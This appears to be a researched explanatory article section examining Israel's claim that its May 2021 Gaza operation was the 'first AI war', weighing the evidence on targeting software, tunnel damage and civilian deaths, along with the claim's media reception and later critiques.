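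By the autumn of 2023, according to *Seek and destroy*, Hamas had repaired the tunnels hit in 2021 and was using them again. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF intel. starts to open up on October 7 failure* reports that the IDF had claimed to have destroyed most of the network, or at least a very substantial part, and had expected rebuilding to take years. The newspaper calls the IDF's view of its strikes "exaggerated" and a fundamental part of the belief that Hamas was deterred.

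The IDF reached a similar verdict in its own inquiry, released in early 2025. According to Jewish Insider's *Stuck in a ‘campaign between wars,’ Israel lost sight of its enemy* (2025), the inquiry found that Israel had mistakenly believed it had countered Hamas's tunnelling, and that Hamas had come out of the 2021 fighting with more confidence and operational capability. DW adds that Hamas had considered launching its planned mass surprise attack as early as May 2021, and that Israeli military intelligence did not know about the plan.

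It is hard to say how much of this counts against the AI. The software may have helped to plot the tunnels correctly, and the bombs may have broken them, but Hamas could still have dug new sections around the breaks. JINSA's officers note that Gaza's soft, sandy soil is easy to excavate. Alternatively, the map may have had gaps. An army that judges its success by its own map will overestimate the damage if a large part of the network is missing from it. The public accounts don't distinguish between these two explanations, so the later findings refute the claim of lasting damage but don't show how good the map was.

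### Precision and the death toll

"Precision" can mean that a bomb lands where the crew aimed it, or that the crew aimed at the right target. A bomb's guidance system controls where it lands, while the software described in 2021 could affect only the choice of target. The casualty figures reflect both and don't separate their effects.

Davies cites a UN count of 260 people killed in Gaza and 450 buildings levelled. *Israel's AI Revolution* (Mhajne, 2023) gives 261 killed and 2,200 injured. Both death tolls are higher than the roughly 240 known at the ceasefire, probably because some of the wounded died later and rescuers recovered more bodies. Israeli strikes did not cause every death. According to IDF data that Davies also cites, about 680 Palestinian rockets fell short inside Gaza and caused civilian casualties.

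Israel said it had killed about 200 militants, while Hamas acknowledged losing 80 fighters. The UN counted 260 dead and classed at least 129 as civilians, 66 of them children, but could not determine the status of many others. Israel's figure is hard to reconcile with the UN's total, since 200 militants and 66 children add up to more than 260. It could still be right if many fighters died in collapsed tunnels and the UN never counted them, or if some of the older children were fighters.

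The Palestinian death toll was far lower than in 2014. The UN's commission of inquiry counted 2,251 deaths in that war, about 45 a day, compared with 24 a day in 2021. But in 2014 Israel also fought on the ground, with tanks and artillery in built-up areas, so much of the difference was not due to software. JINSA's officers also credit the IDF's phone calls and texts to residents before many strikes, the small munitions it dropped on roofs as a final warning, and its use of thousands of guided bombs. Without those bombs, they write, the advances in intelligence "would largely have been for naught".

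The same officers reached a "consensus judgment" that Israel's operations complied with the law of armed conflict. JINSA, which advocates US-Israeli military ties, commissioned their work and calls the task force independent. Several members had held senior legal or intelligence posts. They based their findings on documents, a trip to Israel, and talks with senior Israeli and UN officials. They could therefore learn much about Israeli procedures but little about what had happened at each site in Gaza.

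Human Rights Watch's *Apparent War Crimes During May Fighting* (2021) examined three Israeli strikes that killed 62 civilians and reported no evident military target near any of them. The deadliest, on al-Wahda Street in Gaza City on 16 May, brought down three buildings and killed 44 people. The IDF said it had been aiming at tunnels and an underground command centre. Later that month Michelle Bachelet, then the UN's human rights chief, told the Human Rights Council that such strikes might amount to war crimes if they proved indiscriminate or disproportionate. She also condemned Hamas's rocket fire as a clear violation of the law. The council voted to set up a commission of inquiry.

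These findings conflict less than they seem to. JINSA's officers stress that the lawfulness of an attack depends on what the commander knew and expected beforehand, not only on who died. Investigators at a bomb site can't see the intelligence the commander had. But having sound procedures doesn't prove that the IDF followed them on al-Wahda Street, and the IDF has been slow to publish evidence about particular strikes. It destroyed the al-Jalaa tower, which housed international media, on 15 May but didn't set out its case for doing so until 8 June. JINSA's report itself calls the delay a serious mistake.

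No public evidence ties a particular strike in May 2021, lawful or unlawful, to an AI suggestion. Yoav's examples of the missile commander and the anti-tank unit come closest, but the reports of his talk include no names, dates or places, so no one can check who else died. Al-Wahda Street is another possible case. The IDF credited data analysis with its map of the Metro and said the Metro was its target there. If planners used that map, errors in it, or in their own judgment of what would happen to the houses above, could have contributed to the 44 deaths. The IDF hasn't said which intelligence it relied on.

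## How was the claim received, and was it the first AI war?

The claim spread quickly in the last days of May 2021, but most of the coverage came from a single Jerusalem Post article by Ahronheim, which reported a military briefing. The online magazine EurAsian Times repeated the article's quotations from the officer, the names of the three programs and the belief that AI had shortened the fighting. Faulkner, writing for the Christian site Worthy News, credited The Jerusalem Post in the opening sentence. The technology discussion site Slashdot posted long extracts on 30 May and added no reporting.

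EurAsian Times added background that weakens the claim. After the 2014 war, the IDF's Lotem unit, which writes software for the computing branch, built an application that used field sensors to predict where and when militants would fire rockets from Gaza. The magazine opened by reporting that the IDF claimed the world's first use of AI in a war, but said near the end that armies had probably used AI in many earlier attacks.

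The Russian state broadcaster RT was more hostile. *IDF brags of waging 'first AI war'* (2021), published on 28 May, took its facts from Israeli media but presented Gaza as a place where Israel tests weapons before selling them. RT argued that recurring fighting and Israel's control over access make the territory convenient for field trials, and that Israeli firms then advertise their drones and missile defences abroad as "battle-tested". RT expected critics of Israel to see the AI claim as a sales pitch, but it didn't quote any such critic or identify a buyer.

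Some outlets changed details when they repeated the story. Ahronheim had written that the IDF found hundreds of targets in real time, but did not say which program found them. RT credited them all to Gospel. The health ministry had reported 243 Palestinians killed, and RT described all 243 as civilians just before reporting Israel's claim to have killed 100 militants. All Israel News' *Israel's war with Gaza considered the first artificial intelligence military conflict* went further and called the operation the first use of AI in any military conflict of the 21st century.

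Slashdot readers raised some of the sharpest early objections. One predicted that the IDF would now say "the AI made me do it" after bombing a school or a refugee camp. Another asked whether Israelis would accept their enemies using the same software to choose targets in Israel. A third thought that finding tunnels depended more on advanced sensors than on AI.

No human rights group or campaign against autonomous weapons seems to have commented on the three programs in those weeks, and neither RT nor EurAsian Times quoted a Palestinian source on anything but casualties. One likely reason for the groups' silence is that human rights investigators were looking at the strikes, and nobody outside the IDF could tell whether software had played a part in them. Fortune (2024) points to another likely reason. For years, coverage of experts' warnings about military AI had focused on Terminator-style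 weapons that kill by themselves, and software that sends suggestions to an analyst didn't fit that description.

### The drone swarm

Around the end of June, New Scientist reported that the IDF had flown a swarm of AI-guided drones over Gaza, a story that fitted the "first AI war" claim much better. TurDef's *Israel Uses AI-Controlled Drone Swarms in Combat* credits the Israeli site Walla News, whose source was "Major M.", a company commander in the Paratroopers Brigade. This story didn't depend on Ahronheim's article, though the information again came from the military. Legal Insurrection, an American blog, quotes a more cautious account from The Times of Israel, in which the IDF made limited use of drones to spot rocket launches and attack the sites, and kept this secret until after the fighting.

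ForkLog's *Israel deploys the world’s first AI-guided drone swarm in real combat* reports that AI linked several drones into one network and a human gave the commands, whereas each drone would normally need its own operator. The military said that, to its knowledge, nobody had used this kind of weapon before. Tal Inbar, an Israeli drone expert quoted by UAS Vision, called the attacks a significant milestone but wasn't sure they were a world first. He said this was one of the first times Israel had officially acknowledged using the technology.

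Writers soon merged the drone swarm with the AI-war claim, although the swarm belonged to the paratroopers and the three named programs belonged to Unit 8200. Dunhill (2021) put both in the headline of *First "AI War"*, published on the popular-science site IFLScience on 2 July. The Jerusalem Post had introduced the phrase in English, but its later article *Drone swarms are coming to the Middle East* quoted IFLScience on the "first artificial intelligence (AI) war". The article sensibly added that the war was the first "from Israel's perspective".

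Some accounts omitted the human operator. OECD's *Israel Deploys Autonomous AI Drone Swarms in Combat for the First Time* (2021), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, describes "fully autonomous" drones that found and attacked targets with no human intervention after launch and killed numerous militants. The OECD labels this summary as AI-generated and doesn't present it as its official view.

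### Military readers in 2021 and 2022

Three members of the US House of Representatives, Don Bacon, Elaine Luria and Scott Franklin, took the claim seriously enough to write to the deputy defense secretary, Kathleen Hicks. JINSA published their letter, which probably dates from early 2022. They drew on JINSA's assessment and called the operation an important case study in turning masses of data into usable intelligence. They asked Hicks to have the Pentagon's AI teams consult their Israeli counterparts, to put the subject on the agenda of a new US-Israeli technology working group, and to report back on the lessons.

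The three repeated the phrase "first artificial intelligence (AI) war" without attributing it. They said technology and institutional reform had let the IDF neutralise threats more precisely and much faster than in 2014. They left out JINSA's finding that the IDF had kept no record of the sites its analysts rejected. An American team trying to copy the Israeli method would have needed to know this more than anything else in the assessment.

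*Will emerging technology dominate conventional battlefield?*, a contributed piece for the Australian Army Research Centre, makes a different claim, that this was the first time an army had built AI into conventional air defence and used it in a decisive battle. The AI is software that predicts where each rocket will land, so that Iron Dome can ignore those heading for open ground and save interceptors that cost about $50,000 each. But Iron Dome had done this since it entered service in 2011. The piece also claims that Israel used AI and mobile-phone networks to work out why crowds were gathering, which helped the air force decide where to strike. That would be an alarming use of the technology, but the piece gives no source for it.

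Antebi, who directs a technology programme at Israel's Institute for National Security Studies and is a major in the air force reserve, used the label more loosely. In her 2022 article, "the first artificial intelligence war" is a nickname for an operation that combined air defence, stand-off weapons and many intelligence systems. She also treated how much the technology had contributed to Israel's success as an open question, though the IDF's briefers had presented it as settled. She set out to answer it by comparing the operation with earlier rounds in Gaza, looking at the technology on both sides, and examining failures as well as successes. This is a much better test than anything in the original briefing, although Antebi assumes that Israel achieved "exceptional results" with little harm to civilians.

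### Gaza as a showcase

RT's charge that Gaza serves as a testing ground had resurfaced by July 2023, three months before the next war. *Palestine Becomes Test Field for Israeli Military Artificial Intelligence Technology* (Mada, 2023), an article in the Indonesian newspaper Kompas, made the same charge, drawing on a Bloomberg report about the IDF's use of AI.

After October 2023, it became a standard criticism that Israel used Gaza as a testing ground for military AI, and writers applied it to 2021 in hindsight. Marwa Fatafta, interviewed by il manifesto, called Gaza an "open-air laboratory" and said the unprecedented use of AI there began in May 2021. According to The Cairo Review's *Gaza*, Israel has promoted itself since that operation as a leader in battlefield-tested AI. MERIP's *The Genocide Will Be Automated* (2024) describes how Shalev Hulio, the former head of the spyware company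 NSO Group, announced a technology start-up one month after the Hamas attack.

There is good evidence that Israel promoted its use of AI. Misztal remembered commanders who wanted to talk about little else, and the letter to Hicks shows that the message reached Washington. The evidence that Israel fights in order to test its products is much weaker. Hamas fired the opening rockets in 2021, and Gospel was an intelligence unit's in-house software, not a product RT could point to in a catalogue. Any army that fights often will have a lot of battle-tested equipment, whatever its motives.

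A good demonstration doesn't prove much about performance. The Cairo Review reports that Israel showed the chair of NATO's military committee its automated Gaza border a week before Hamas broke through it on 7 October 2023. The Jerusalem Post wrote in 2025 that the AI-based intelligence system had not worked as expected.

### Speed and human review

The worry that speed weakens human review arose mostly in response to the later war. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies military technology, told Brumfiel in December 2023 that producing targets faster leaves reviewers less room for judgement. Mimran warned of automation bias in the same article. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, said that after a mistaken strike it would be unclear whether the analyst, the programmer or the officer who gathered the training data was responsible.

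Some American officers share part of this concern. In GZERO Media's *What Israel's use of AI in Gaza revealed about their civilian harm* (2026), the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson discusses evidence that very little time passed between the software's output and the strike. The officials she interviewed saw no breach of the law of war, but they thought Israel was "leaning in towards autonomous processes".

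The IDF responds that a human analyst decides what to do with each recommendation. The Jerusalem Post reported in 2025 that high-ranking officers also check every target independently against international law. A former senior officer told the newspaper that AI helps the IDF distinguish civilians from fighters, and called the reports of wrongly identified targets "a lie". According to the Washington Post investigation in the NZ Herald, the IDF also uses machine learning to predict how many civilians a strike might affect, which can help with the review.

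Suchman and Mimran accept that a person approves every target but doubt that the person has time to think, so pointing to an officer's approval doesn't answer them. Average review times and the share of suggestions that analysts reject would be a better reply, but the IDF hasn't published them.

The known numbers for May 2021 weaken this worry. The Targets Directorate had put about 200 targeting soldiers in one place. At Kochavi's rate of 100 new targets a day, they had an average of two soldier-days for each target. If Yoav's figure of 200 targets was the total for the whole operation, the average was eleven. These averages are crude, since most of those soldiers could not approve a target, and a launcher that may vanish within minutes gets far less attention than a command post. Still, they don't suggest that nobody had time to look at the targets.

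### AI as legal cover

Other critics worry less about errors than about how AI helps the people who order the bombing. Downey (2025) argues in *The alibi of AI* that automated targeting helps excuse governments that choose to keep fighting "forever wars". In *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, published by +972 on 30 November, Ben Daniel (2026) applies a similar argument in detail to the war that began in October 2023.

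Ben Daniel starts with a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into that war, later described in the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, said the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why not 5,000. Halevi replied that the army didn't have 5,000 approved targets, and Netanyahu said he didn't care about targets: "Bring down buildings." By 10 November the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets. In Ben Daniel's view, AI closed the gap between the destruction the government wanted and what the army's procedures allowed it to approve. Under the laws of war, each attack is judged separately, so if software supplies thousands of targets and an officer finds each strike acceptable, nobody has to judge the total.

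Ben Daniel argues that greater accuracy doesn't solve this problem. As Israeli bombs became more precise, the number of unintended victims grew, because precision became a reason to use force more often.

The IDF says the opposite, that tools such as Gospel allow precise attacks with "minimal harm to those not involved". Ben Daniel's own anecdote suggests a different objection. A prime minister who says he doesn't care about targets might have got the bombing he wanted without any software, and air forces flattened cities long before AI. Ben Daniel answers that without the software the army could not have bombed on this scale or given the bombing legal sanction in its own strike rooms. The point about legal sanction is more convincing, because an officer who needs a file on each building depends on whatever produces the files.

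This argument applies only weakly to 2021. The IDF struck as many targets in those first 48 hours of the later war as in all eleven days of Guardian of the Walls, and software had found perhaps 200 of the 2021 targets. But the claim that AI made the bombing more humane had already appeared by May 2021, when RT and EurAsian Times both reported that the IDF credited AI with reducing civilian casualties. Neither offered evidence. The Slashdot reader who joked about blaming the AI had noticed the same possibility four years before Downey's article.

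### What "first" could mean

If "first AI war" means the first war in which an army used AI, the claim is false. Lotem's rocket-prediction software came after the 2014 war. In 2017, the Pentagon set up Project Maven, a programme to find objects in drone and satellite imagery with machine learning, and was using it against the Islamic State group by the end of that year. Anthony King, a professor of defence studies at the University of Exeter, told Brumfiel that armies all over the world had been experimenting with AI for more than a decade.

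The claim is a little stronger if it means the first use of AI to choose targets. Maven's early software marked vehicles and people in video for an analyst, which is close to what Unit 9900 did with images of Gaza. Gospel went further by recommending a target. Brumfiel thinks Israel's use of Gospel to generate a full set of targets "may be unique", though he was writing about the later war.

In 2020, a year before Guardian of the Walls, drones in Libya may have chosen and attacked targets without an analyst. A UN panel of experts reported in March 2021 that forces allied with the government in Tripoli had used Kargu-2 drones, small Turkish-made aircraft that explode on their target, against retreating fighters. The panel described the Kargu-2 as able to attack without a data link to its operator, but it didn't show that the drones were operating in that mode or that they killed anyone. Inbar's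 caution about the swarm also applies here, because armies keep these systems secret and may have used them before the first acknowledged case.

The remaining question is whether AI was used on a large enough scale in 2021 to justify the claim. King believed the 2023 war might be the first in which an army used AI-generated targets widely enough to try to influence a whole operation. Brumfiel describes 2021 as one of Gospel's first trials. By Yoav's figure, new AI-assisted targets made up about 13% of those struck, which is a lot for a trial but not enough to show that AI shaped the campaign. The best evidence that it did is the work done before the 2021 operation on target folders and the map of the Metro, but nobody has published a measure of how much of that work was due to software. The unnamed officer's phrase, "a first-of-its-kind campaign for the IDF", is therefore much easier to defend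 than the headline.

### Later "first AI wars"

The former officer who spoke to The Jerusalem Post in 2025 applied the phrase "first AI war" to Israel's current fighting in Gaza, Lebanon, Yemen and Iran, though the newspaper pointed out that the IDF had already used it for the 2021 operation. The officer said that on some days the IDF had 400 new targets and hit half of them the same day, and that 80% of its strikes during the 2024 ground war in Lebanon were "AI-driven". If those figures are even roughly right, the phrase fits the later fighting far better than the 2021 operation in terms of scale. MERIP, by contrast, uses "first" as an accusation, quoting a description of the Gaza war as "the world's first AI-assisted genocide".

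The attribution of the claim also changed over time. In 2024, The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* reported that an intelligence official had said in 2021 that Israel had just won its first "AI war". Ahronheim had attributed the label to the military, not to the officer.

In March 2026 the label was applied to the war between the United States and Iran. O'Reilly (2026) interviewed the political commentator Nina Schick for the New Statesman under the headline "This is the first AI war". Schick was interested in AI as an instrument of state power, and in the electricity and computing capacity it needs. Hayman had used the same words in 2021 about machines that saved his analysts months of work.
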